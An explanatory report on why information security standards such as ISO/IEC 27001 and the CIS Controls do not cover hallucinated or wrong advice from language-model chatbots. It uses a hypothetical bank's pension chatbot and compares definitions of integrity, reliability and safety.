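# Hallucination, toxicity and wrong advice from language models: why security standards leave them out and what governs them instead

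## Security standards and language model outputs: the background

A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. It can produce falsehoods, abuse or damaging advice even when nobody has attacked it and every security measure around it works. Many companies follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, or the CIS Controls, a list of defensive measures from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit. Neither has a control aimed at this kind of output. AI standards, financial regulation and liability law are among the instruments that address it, or try to.

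A hypothetical bank has a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how much of her pension she can withdraw without paying tax, and the chatbot gives a figure that is too high. She withdraws the money and later receives an unexpected tax bill. The bank investigates and finds no failure by the usual measures of information security. No intruder entered the network, nobody tampered with the model or the pension records, no customer data leaked, and the service ran all day without a fault.

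Real chatbots have made similar mistakes. The British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" (an ISA is a tax-free savings account), although the allowance is £20,000. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT missed the error and gave confident advice that could have put the saver in breach of the tax authority's rules. The person asking supplied the false figure here, while the bank's chatbot produces its own, but in both cases the software worked normally. In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, about one in six said they always or often rely on AI for financial advice.

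Limiting a chatbot to good sources helps, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, explains official guidance and directs people to the relevant pages. When the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried it on common tax questions, it answered some simple ones well, such as whether a person with £5,000 of bank interest must complete a tax return. But the magazine Tax Adviser warns that the chatbot's answers can sound authoritative without fully reflecting the tax rules.

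### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

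The scores come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This makes many true statements likely, because the text contains many of them and raters tend to prefer them. But the generation loop has no step that checks a sentence against the pension rules. A bank can add such a check. It can also insert the relevant rules into the model's input, which makes the right figure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

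Suppose the rules let the bank's customer take 25 per cent of her pension free of tax. When the model reaches that figure in its answer, it gives "25" a probability of 80 per cent, "30" a probability of 15 per cent and "40" a probability of 5 per cent. If 1,000 customers ask, about 200 of them will get a wrong figure. A customer who asks twice, in separate conversations, has roughly a one in three chance of seeing two different figures. A wrong figure also affects the rest of the answer, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. Once it has written "30", it may well go on to explain, fluently, why 30 per cent is the limit.

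The bank can lower the temperature. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. That raises the probability of "25" to about 96 per cent and cuts the wrong answers from 200 in 1,000 to about 38. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time, so the answers barely vary. This helps only if the most likely token is right. If the model had given "30" the top score, the same setting would give almost every customer who asked the wrong figure, and the bank might mistake consistent answers for accurate ones.

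Answers also vary for reasons other than the random draw. A customer may word the question differently or have said something earlier in the conversation that shifts the probabilities. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version. Answers also differ between products. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports on a University of Georgia study that compared AI tools and found their financial advice inconsistent.

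### Hallucination, toxicity and wrong advice

"Output failure" here means a false, abusive or damaging output that a language model produces without being attacked. The term covers hallucination, toxicity and wrong advice.

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) gives a made-up citation and a wrong number as examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". Toxicity is abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful content in a model's output. Wrong advice is a recommendation that is incorrect, incomplete or unsuitable for the person who asked, even if each sentence is true.

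The bank's false pension figure is a hallucination. If the chatbot then recommends a withdrawal based on it, the chatbot has given the customer wrong advice as well. Advice can also be wrong without a hallucination. A chatbot might explain the tax rules perfectly and then recommend cashing in the whole pension to someone who will need the income at 80. Checking each sentence of that answer against the tax rules would find no error.

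### What information security protects

Information security has a more specific meaning than the everyday phrase suggests. The reference point is ISO/IEC 27000, an overview of the family of standards to which ISO/IEC 27001 belongs. The final draft of its latest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), defines information security as the preservation of three properties of information, which practitioners call the triad:

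- **Confidentiality:** unauthorised people, organisations and processes cannot obtain the information.
- **Integrity:** the information has the "property of accuracy and completeness", though other standards define integrity as freedom from improper modification, and the difference matters for false answers.
- **Availability:** those with authorisation can reach and use the information when they need it.

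Information security covers accidents as well as attacks. ISO has illustrated a risk to integrity with a staff member who accidentally deletes a row in a file, and a risk to availability with a database that goes offline because of server problems and poor backups. The ISO/IEC 27000 draft lists human error, fire, flood and climate change as sources of threats, alongside espionage and sabotage. So the lack of an attacker cannot by itself explain why the bank's pension answer falls outside information security.

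Security staff describe their work with four more words. An asset is something of value to the organisation. In ISO/IEC 27000, it can be information or the technology, processes and people associated with that information. A threat is a potential cause of harm to an asset, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. These definitions of threat and vulnerability follow ordinary usage in the field. The 2026 draft defines neither word because ISO and IEC decided that ISO/IEC 27000 should no longer be a terminology document. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, and risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be.

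At the bank, the customer records are an asset, a criminal with a stolen password is a threat, a login page that requires only a password is a vulnerability, and a second login step is a control. These terms fit because the records exist before the criminal arrives and the bank can put a control between them. The terms fit the pension answer less well, because the bank's records are intact and the fault is in a sentence the model generated only after a customer typed a question.

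### ISO/IEC 27001 and its auditors

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how well a particular product performs. It covers the information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle risks to its information.

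The final draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets out the procedure. An organisation first decides which parts of its business the system covers. It then identifies the risks "associated with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability" of the information within that scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept, and chooses controls where the risk is too high.

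The organisation then compares its chosen controls with Annex A, a reference list, to make sure it has not overlooked anything necessary. According to ISO, the 2022 edition has 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. They cover matters such as access control, cryptography and incident management. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies doing so, and it may design its own. It records these decisions in the Statement of Applicability. The risk owners must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

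Certification is voluntary, and organisations usually seek it to reassure customers, business partners and regulators. *ISO 27001 explained*, from the certification body DQS, lists banks and other financial institutions, healthcare providers, public authorities and software companies among the users. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates worldwide, covering 179,877 sites. According to *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*, a certificate from an accredited body lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

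The auditor checks whether the management system meets the requirements by reviewing the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability, the internal audits and management reviews, and evidence that the organisation does what its documents describe. For example, TÜV SÜD (2025) certifies that DIN, the German standards institute, "has established and applies an Information Security Management System" for the development, operation and support of certain digital platforms. The certificate does not cover whether the content on those platforms is correct.

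A certificate for the bank would likewise show a customer that the bank manages risks to its information in an orderly way, but not that anyone had asked the chatbot pension questions and checked the answers. Because the bank sets the scope of its own system, the certificate might not cover the chatbot at all, and she would have to read the scope to find out.

### The CIS Controls

The CIS Controls, currently at version 8.1, are more concrete than ISO/IEC 27001, under which an organisation works out what it needs from its own risk assessment. CIS has already chosen the measures, which it describes as a prioritised set of safeguards against the most prevalent cyber attacks on systems and networks.

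CIS's *18 is the new 20* lists 18 Controls, each a group of related actions, which together contain 153 Safeguards. The first Control is an inventory of the organisation's computers and other equipment, because an organisation cannot defend a machine it has forgotten about. CIS also sorts the Safeguards into three Implementation Groups, so that an organisation with little money or expertise knows where to begin. CIS calls the starting group of 56 Safeguards basic cyber hygiene and regards it as an emerging minimum standard for every enterprise.

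CIS says thousands of enterprises use the Controls, and several legal and regulatory frameworks refer to them. Assessment differs from an ISO audit. An organisation can assess itself with a CIS tool in which staff answer questions about each Safeguard, colleagues validate the answers, and the organisation compares its results with those of an anonymous group of peers in its industry. It can also hire an outside assessor, and CIS runs an accreditation scheme for firms that do this work. Both methods check whether the Safeguards are in place. An assessor at the bank would want to see the chatbot's servers in the inventory, restrictions on who can change its settings, and logs of its activity. The bank could have had all of these in place when the customer received her false figure.

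In its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), CIS acknowledges that the Controls "were written before generative AI became an enterprise platform" and describes language models as probabilistic. The guide interprets the existing Controls for systems that generate text. Its examples of risks peculiar to these systems include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a model draws on. In *Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows*, Ventura (2026) finds more generally that existing security frameworks do not focus on AI and need interpretation before they work for it. In Ventura's view, frameworks written for AI have the opposite weakness because they assume that ordinary security is already in place.

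### ISO's standards for AI

The ISO and IEC information security standards, the family numbered from 27000, leave out hallucination, toxicity and wrong advice, but the two bodies also publish standards for artificial intelligence. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system. A company that displays "ISO certification" next to its chatbot may therefore mean either kind of standard. The standards have separate certificates, and Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an annual count of certificates worldwide, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time.

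## Why ISO 27001 and the CIS Controls have no control for a wrong answer

The bank in the pension example could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, put all 153 CIS Safeguards in place and still give a customer the wrong tax-free figure. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. ISO/IEC 27001 and the CIS Controls protect information and the systems that handle it.
2. Their controls act on assets, access, configuration and incidents.
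3. A language model can give a wrong answer while all of these are in order.
4. Therefore a customer can learn nothing about the correctness of the chatbot's answers from the bank's compliance with either.

The argument mostly holds, but its conclusion is slightly too strong. Its first premise also depends on what "integrity" means, and standards bodies disagree about that.

### Testing the premises

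The first premise is easy to defend for the CIS Controls. CIS chose its Safeguards to stop common cyber attacks, and nobody attacked the bank. ISO/IEC 27001 is broader because it also covers accidents. The third edition of ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2014) describes the family of standards as a way for organisations to manage "the security of their information assets", with financial information and intellectual property as examples. The bank's written tax guidance is clearly such an asset, but it is less clear whether a sentence the chatbot composes for one customer is one too.

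Wrong outputs can become a security matter when security staff rely on them. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) examines developers who use language models to design and build security systems, and finds that many of the resulting risks go against good security practice. If a model writes a faulty firewall rule and an engineer installs it, the mistake may let an attacker in. The pension customer who acts on a false figure loses money, but her mistake doesn't give anyone unauthorised access. Ludvigsen would not call her case a security failure, because he uses "security" only for failures that adversaries cause and classes accidents and design flaws as safety problems.

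The second premise is roughly right. Some of the 93 controls in Annex A deal with other matters, such as staff screening and legal obligations, but none requires anyone to check whether a system gives customers true information. The closest wording is in the guidance for control 8.26, on application security requirements. ISO/IEC 27002, the companion standard that explains how to carry out the controls, mentions "output controls" in that guidance, with attention to who may access the output.

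The 2005 edition of ISO 27001 had a control for wrong output. Control A.12.2.4 in Annex A, "output data validation", required organisations to validate the data that an application produced, to ensure that its processing of stored information was correct and appropriate to the circumstances. That wording would fit a chatbot that reads the bank's tax guidance and reports the wrong figure. ISO and IEC dropped the control in the 2013 edition and did not restore it in the 2022 edition. The gap is therefore not inherent to information security, since this control at least partly filled it.

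The token example already supports the third premise, since about 200 customers in 1,000 got a wrong figure from a model that was working normally. But the premise is only that this can happen, and some wrong answers do have a security cause. An attacker might plant a false allowance in the documents the chatbot draws on, or an employee might overwrite this year's tax table with last year's. Security controls can prevent both.

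This is why "nothing" in the conclusion is too strong. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, 50 because someone corrupted a document and 200 because of the model's random draw. Good security could remove the 50, so a customer who knows that the bank is compliant has some reason to think that tampering didn't cause a wrong answer. But she can't tell whether 200 errors remain or 2, because the bank would get the same certificate either way.

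### The chatbot and the nearest controls

Five areas of security work come closest to covering the pension answer. The control numbers below come from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and version 8.1 of the CIS Controls.

| Area | ISO/IEC 27001:2022, Annex A | CIS Controls v8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier management | 5.19 to 5.22, and 5.23 for cloud services | Control 15 |
| Security testing | 8.29 | Safeguard 16.13 and Control 18 |
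| Change management | 8.32 | No control of this name; the nearest is Safeguard 4.1, on secure configuration |
| Logging and monitoring | 8.15 and 8.16 | Controls 8 and 13 |
| Incident response | 5.24 to 5.28 | Control 17 |

**Supplier management.** If the bank rents its model from another company, both standards expect it to put security requirements in the contract and monitor the supplier afterwards. Monitoring could reveal that the supplier keeps customer conversations for longer than agreed. Control 5.22 also covers changes to the service, so the bank could use it to demand notice before the supplier replaces the model. The notice would warn the bank that answers may change, but someone would still have to test the new model's answers about pensions. Neither the supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate nor the bank's own shows that those answers are correct.

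Security testers try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance or ignore its instructions, and the chatbot passes if they can't. They have no reason to ask an ordinary question about tax-free withdrawals, because it isn't an attack. A tester who happened to ask one and knew the rule might notice that the answer was wrong, but the bank can't count on that.

**Change management** is the most promising of the five. Control 8.32 applies to changes in general, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 includes testing before a change goes live. The bank could add 300 pension questions with known answers to its release procedure and reject any new version that gets too many wrong. But it could also meet the control by testing only that the new version runs and that its security settings are intact. A wrong answer can also occur without any change, because the model draws its tokens at random.

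**Logging and monitoring.** A good log contains the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and the time. Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or a sudden transfer of a large amount of data. It misses the wrong "30 per cent" figure because a fluent sentence containing it looks like every other answer. Once somebody has found the error by other means, the bank can search the log for everyone who received the same figure and warn them before they withdraw money. For customers, this may be the most valuable thing any of the five areas provides.

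When the customer complains about the wrong answer, the bank must decide whether it is a security incident. ISO 27001's control 5.25 requires the bank to assess security events and decide which of them count as information security incidents. CIS Safeguard 17.9 similarly requires thresholds that separate incidents from events. The *AI Threat Glossary*, from the Isle of Man government's CSC, has separate entries for hallucinations and for AI security incidents, which it defines as events that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. An analyst using this glossary would probably pass the complaint to customer services and close the security ticket. However, ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so a colleague might want to keep the ticket open.

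### Whether integrity includes being true

The colleague's argument is good, and it is the most serious objection to the first premise. ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, so by the plain meaning of the words the answer "30 per cent" lacks integrity. The bank should therefore include the risk of such answers in its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment.

This reading is much harder to defend under American law. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which sets security duties for US federal agencies, defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and includes non-repudiation and authenticity. Sinclair's *Integrity*, a page from an American college, quotes this definition from section 3542 of title 44 of the US Code, but it has been in section 3552 since 2014. Nobody modified or destroyed any information at the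 bank, so under FISMA's wording its information still has integrity.

Other bodies also define integrity inconsistently, sometimes within their own publications. The IEC publishes ISO/IEC 27000 jointly with ISO, yet its own online vocabulary, Electropedia's *integrity* (2019), defines the integrity of data as the property of not having been altered or destroyed "in an unauthorized and undetected manner". The telecommunications glossary entry ATIS's *integrity* includes a broad sense, covering the logical correctness and reliability of an operating system, and a narrow one, protection against unauthorised modification or destruction. It also cites a definition from CESG, formerly the British government's information security authority, that adds the prevention of unauthorised *creation*. The chatbot's false answer is a new creation, but it is authorised in the sense that security staff give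 the word, because the bank put the chatbot on its website to create answers.

Three versions of the pension story show how the definitions differ. In the first, an intruder changes "25" to "30" in the bank's tax guidance, which is an integrity failure under all of them. In the second, the government changes the limit and nobody at the bank updates the guidance. This fails ISO's definition because the guidance is now inaccurate, but passes FISMA's because nobody has modified it improperly. In the third, the original story, the guidance is correct and the model writes "30" anyway. This also passes FISMA's definition, and whether it passes ISO's is the point in dispute.

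It is a weak reply to the objection to say that ISO means stored information, such as the guidance, and not claims that a program has just generated. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 treated information as something to protect in any form, including speech. The bank also saves its chats, so the false answer becomes stored information within moments.

Once the answer is saved, however, the controls that protect the log's integrity have to preserve the wrong figure. A saved chat is accurate if it matches what the chatbot wrote, so if an employee later corrects the 30 to 25, the record becomes false and the bank loses the evidence that it misled a customer.

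A better reply is that the wording around the definition implies accuracy that already exists. ISO/IEC 27000 describes information security as the *preservation* of integrity, and ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to assess risks from its *loss*. The chatbot's figure was false from the start, so it had no accuracy to lose. The 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 was clearer, defining integrity as "safeguarding the accuracy and completeness of assets". Some current explanations use similar wording, such as Cyber Policy Portal's description of integrity as protecting accuracy and completeness. *What is Integrity*, from the consultancy High Table, gives three examples of damage to information that was sound beforehand: a hacker alters financial records, a software bug corrupts a file transfer, and an employee deletes an important document.

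Even this reply isn't conclusive. If a bank launched a website that never worked, most people would call that an availability problem, although the site had no availability to lose.

ISO and IEC also have a separate data quality standard that lists accuracy and completeness among the characteristics of good data, which suggests that they deal with correctness elsewhere. According to iTeh's *Software engineering*, a summary of this standard, it excludes short-lived data that nobody retains, so it would cover a chatbot's answers only if the bank kept them. But the standard also lists confidentiality and availability, which certainly belong to security, so a property can fall under both data quality and security.

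On balance, the narrow reading fits the standard better, because it matches both the wording about preservation and loss and the controls in Annex A. ISO's definition doesn't rule out the broad reading, so a bank could still adopt it, but its risk assessment would then include a risk for which Annex A has no specific control.

### Controls that the bank designs itself

ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation add its own controls, so the bank can use one that isn't listed. The latest edition of ISO/IEC 27000 (ISO/IEC, 2026) puts ISO/IEC 27002 and similar lists under the heading "Candidate necessary information security controls", which means the controls in them are suggestions for an organisation to consider.

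The bank could therefore write its own control. Before each release, a pensions specialist would ask the chatbot 300 questions, and the bank would hold back the release if more than six answers were wrong. The bank would include the control in its Statement of Applicability, and the auditor could then check whether the specialist did the tests and whether anyone overruled the results. This would be an improvement, and it shows that the second premise describes Annex A better than it describes everything a certified organisation might do.

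Still, the bank must first accept the broad reading of integrity, or find another reason to treat wrong answers as an information security risk. It must also choose the limit itself. Six wrong answers in 300 is 2 per cent, and ISO/IEC 27001 does not help an auditor decide whether that rate is tolerable for pension questions. An auditor could just as readily accept a limit of 30, provided that the bank had followed its own procedure for accepting risk.

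Another bank might read integrity narrowly, write no such control and receive a certificate too. A customer comparing the two certificates could not tell which bank had tested its chatbot. The difference would appear in the Statements of Applicability, which certified organisations do not have to publish.

The CIS Controls leave less room for this argument because they are a fixed list of 153 Safeguards. A test of pension answers goes beyond that list, so an assessor measuring the bank against it would give no credit for the test, excellent idea though it may be.

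### A comparison of four frameworks in 2024

Researchers noticed the gap early. In *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) examined how ready four frameworks were for language models: ISO/IEC 27001; ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems; a draft of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0; and COBIT 2019, an IT governance framework from the professional association ISACA.

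Their rubric covered seven areas of security work, including incident response, staff training and process automation. For each area, they set out what a language model could do, what risk it would bring and which articles of the draft EU AI Act applied. In incident response, for example, a model could detect and report incidents automatically but might misclassify them. The researchers gave each framework a pass or fail on opportunities, risks and readiness for the Act. They chose this over a graded score because they thought finer numbers would give a false precision to such abstract texts.

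They also checked their work by giving ChatGPT-4 and Claude their conclusions and the relevant parts of each framework. If either model disagreed, the researchers restarted the analysis, even when the objection looked like a hallucination. Two experts who had not worked on the original analysis then reviewed the result and could send it back. The expert review is stronger evidence than the models' approval, because researchers who keep revising their case until two models accept it will probably get that acceptance whether or not the case is right.

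| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 (draft) | 5/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 7/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 7/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The risk of misleading content, which came under process automation, was the only one of the seven risks on which all four frameworks failed, including the one that ISO and IEC wrote for AI. McIntosh and colleagues recommended confidence scores for outputs, more openness about training data, continuous tests for bias, and checkpoints where a human expert validates the model's output. They stressed the word "expert" because a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may approve a plausible mistake.

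The scores are less reliable than they look, because the researchers don't seem to have applied one consistent threshold. ISO/IEC 27001 got full marks for opportunities because its general wording leaves room for language models, although it never mentions them. It failed on most of the risks, where its wording is equally general. Yet it passed on staff training and policy checks, even though the researchers found no explicit directions there on language model risks.

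The study's setting also differs from the bank's. McIntosh and colleagues focused mainly on language models that help with security work, such as drafting policies or sorting incidents. They defined hallucination broadly, to include outputs at odds with mainstream human values and expectations. Their result on misleading content fits the pension chatbot, but they did not test a case like it.

The preprint names the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 but cites controls such as A.12.4.1, A.16.1 and A.18.1, which belong to the 2013 edition. Annex A in the 2022 edition runs only from 5 to 8. The preprint also cites A.7.2 for security knowledge, which fits the 2013 edition, whereas 7.2 in the 2022 edition covers physical entry to buildings. It cites A.12.4.1 for the separation of environments, but that control covered event logs even in the 2013 edition. The researchers may have worked partly from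 an outdated list. This probably did not affect the result on misleading content, because none of the 11 controls added in 2022 concerns whether a system's output is true.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. NIST published the final version of CSF 2.0 two days after the date on the preprint. McIntosh and colleagues had proposed revising all four frameworks over one year, starting work on hallucination in the second quarter, but ISO/IEC 27001 is still in its 2022 edition. They left out the CIS Controls because they considered these less widely adopted worldwide than the four they chose, and suggested that later researchers include them.

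### The CIS guides for AI

In April 2026, CIS released three companion guides with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security. One covers language models, another covers AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks), and the third covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools and data. In its announcement, CIS (2026) says the language model guide covers risks related to prompts, context handling and the exposure of sensitive information.

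Two phrases in CIS's descriptions of its guides could cover checking whether an answer is true, which might give the bank hope. CIS's summary of the language model guide lists "deterministically controlling probabilistic outputs" among the main concerns. Its article on how the three guides fit together describes a security lifecycle that ends when outputs are "reviewed, redacted, or minimized".

The surrounding material points to a narrower meaning. A deterministic control is a fixed rule that, unlike the model, gives the same result every time. *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling*, an implementation guide by an unnamed third party, quotes the language model guide's commentary on Safeguard 16.10, which concerns secure design. Under that commentary, developers should keep the system's instructions apart from untrusted input and never rely on a model to authorise an action. If a customer asks the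 chatbot to move money, ordinary software must check that the account is hers. But she is allowed to ask the pension question and the chatbot is allowed to answer it, so the rule has nothing to block.

"Redacted" and "minimized" also suit secrets better than errors. A reviewer would redact another customer's account number, but redacting the false "30 per cent" would leave the customer with no answer. "Reviewed" could cover both. A pensions specialist would stop the false figure, but a reviewer looking for personal data would let it through, and the article doesn't specify which kind of reviewer CIS has in mind.

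A bank could catch some false figures with a deterministic control, such as one that compares every percentage in a pension answer with an approved table and blocks any that don't match. This would work for the tax-free limit, but not for a recommendation to cash in the whole pension, which might contain no wrong number. The third-party implementation guide describes a check on outputs, but it looks for leaked instructions, unauthorised use of tools, unexpected personal data and answers in the wrong format. It would miss "30 per cent" in place of "25 per cent" because both have the same format.

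The guide comes closest to addressing accuracy when it discusses what goes into the model. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* warns that bad data can reach a model through an attack or by accident, for example from another system, and can change its behaviour dramatically. A bank that followed this advice might well catch a corrupted tax table before its chatbot used it. The article's other main topics are data leakage, how hosting options differ, and the model supply chain. CIS says the guide treats model security as "a data, configuration, and supply-chain problem".

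Astrix, the principal author of the guides to language models and agents, does not list accuracy among the topics of the language model guide. In *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Astrix executive Jonathan Sander (2026) says the guide covers prompt injection, context handling, exposure of sensitive data, access controls and supply chain risk. Astrix sells security for the accounts and keys that AI agents use, so Sander has a reason to emphasise access, but CIS's own descriptions leave out accuracy too.

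CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* requires a person in the loop for high-impact actions and encourages a fixed check on every action an agent proposes. A bank would presumably apply this to an agent about to pay out someone's pension. A chatbot that only tells a customer how much she can withdraw takes no such action, but she may then make the withdrawal herself and owe the same tax.

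In July 2026, CIS added a workbook to help organisations apply this guidance. CIS (2026) divides the workbook into asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chain management, and data protection. It has no heading for factual accuracy either. The detailed commentary on some Safeguards may still mention accuracy, but CIS does not claim that the guides will make answers correct, and a bank should not adopt them for that purpose.

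The CIS Controls have no control for a wrong answer, but CIS is aware of hallucination. Its chief technology officer, Kathleen Moriarty, also teaches at Georgetown University, where students began in autumn 2023 to cite convincing but false material from blogs and vendors. *The LLM Misinformation Problem I Was Not Expecting*, an article by Moriarty, traces the problem to companies that published language model output without checking it. Some of the material described "AI operating systems", which Moriarty says do not exist. One text was so convincing that Moriarty had to consult other experts to be sure it was wrong. The article recommends checking the credentials of authors and sources, and labelling CIS's own blog posts with the level of review they have received. Moriarty treats false output as a matter for editors and teachers, and does not propose a new Safeguard.

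The bank could combine the CIS Controls with a framework written for AI, as Ventura recommends in a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. But Ventura also finds that the two kinds of framework are not integrated and are hard to translate between. If the bank's security team reports on one and its AI team on the other, each may assume that the other is responsible for the pension answers.

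## How reliability, safety and security are told apart

A wrong answer is usually classed as a failure of reliability, safety or security, and the bank has to decide which before it can make one team responsible. The definitions overlap, and the same false sentence can fall under different ones depending on where it came from.

Suppose a bank charges £300 to arrange a loan, but its chatbot gives a customer a figure of £30. She takes out the loan and pays £270 more than she expected. The chatbot bases its answers on a fee document, and she could have received the same wrong answer in any of three ways. The document may have been right, and the model produced the wrong figure anyway. An employee may have dropped a zero while updating the document, and the model copied the mistake. Or an intruder may have broken into the bank's network and changed the figure, which the model then copied.

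### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on dependable computing, which at first dealt only with non-malicious faults and later took in attacks. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They divide it into five attributes:

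- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modifications and repairs

Security, in their scheme, combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. It also narrows integrity, because for security purposes "improper" means "unauthorised".

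In the taxonomy, a fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure happens when the service that users receive departs from correct service. In the clerical case, the employee's slip is the fault and the "30" in the document is the error. The failure happens only when the chatbot shows that figure to a customer. If nobody asks about loans before someone corrects the document, the error never causes a failure. The intruder's edit can lead to a failure in the same way, but it is a malicious fault.

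The chain can also continue beyond the chatbot. When one system relies on another, the second system's failure is a fault for the first. People also count as systems in the taxonomy. The customer's budget now contains an error, which becomes a failure when she can't pay the fee.

The fault behind the model's guess is harder to find, since nobody mistyped anything and the software ran as its developers wrote it. But the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues also includes deliberate, non-malicious faults, which are bad decisions that people often recognise as faults only after a failure. Many are trade-offs made for performance or cost. The bank's decision to let a model quote fees with no check on the figures could be such a fault. The error is then the wrong token the program has drawn, and a check at that point could still prevent the failure.

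In all three cases the failure concerns content, not timing, and it is "unsignaled", meaning that the user gets no warning. The cases may differ in consistency. If the error comes from a wrong document, every customer will probably be told £30, whereas if the model is guessing, some may be told £30 and others £300. This difference can help an investigator find the cause, but it isn't proof, because a low temperature setting can make wrong guesses consistent too.

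Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is meant to do, even if the written specification doesn't cover it. They accept that this leaves some failures open to dispute. If the bank's specification required only polite answers within three seconds, the "£30" answer would still be a failure even though it met the specification.

### Reliability and safety in the standards

The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, lists reliability, accuracy, safety and security as separate properties (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2022). The standard defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The word "intended" matters because a chatbot that quoted every customer £30 would be consistent even if that price were wrong.

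The same wording appears in the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the information security vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) reproduces it, along with a note to the definition of information security saying that reliability "can also be involved". The note gives slight support to anyone at the bank who wants the security risk assessment to cover wrong answers.

The vocabulary also has an older engineering definition, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This version lends itself to arithmetic. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that n answers in a row are all correct is

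R(n) = (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, the chatbot has about a 36 per cent chance of answering 50 fee questions without a mistake. An error rate that sounds small for one customer therefore makes at least one mistake likely over a morning's work.

The usual reference for safety is ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that put safety requirements into standards. Its 2014 edition defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. So a safe product can still carry some risk, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable. In ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary, a safe system similarly does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

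It is debatable whether losing £270 counts as harm under these definitions. Money is property in the everyday sense, but "damage to property" more naturally suggests a burnt kitchen than an unexpected fee. Under the 2004 taxonomy, the loss would have to be catastrophic. Losing £270 is not catastrophic for most borrowers, although a large tax bill on a pension might be. Financial services need a broader definition of harm that includes losing money, or hardly any bad financial answer could count as a safety failure.

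NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. A chatbot that is consistently wrong fails this first characteristic, because validity requires evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. NIST refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. A bank that follows those references will probably have different specialists for safety and security.

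### Harm when no part is broken

Car makers have already had to deal with a problem much like the model's guess. They have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. But an emergency braking system can fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun even when its camera, wiring and software all work as designed. ISO 26262 offers little help there because it covers departures from the intended function, which is assumed to be safe.

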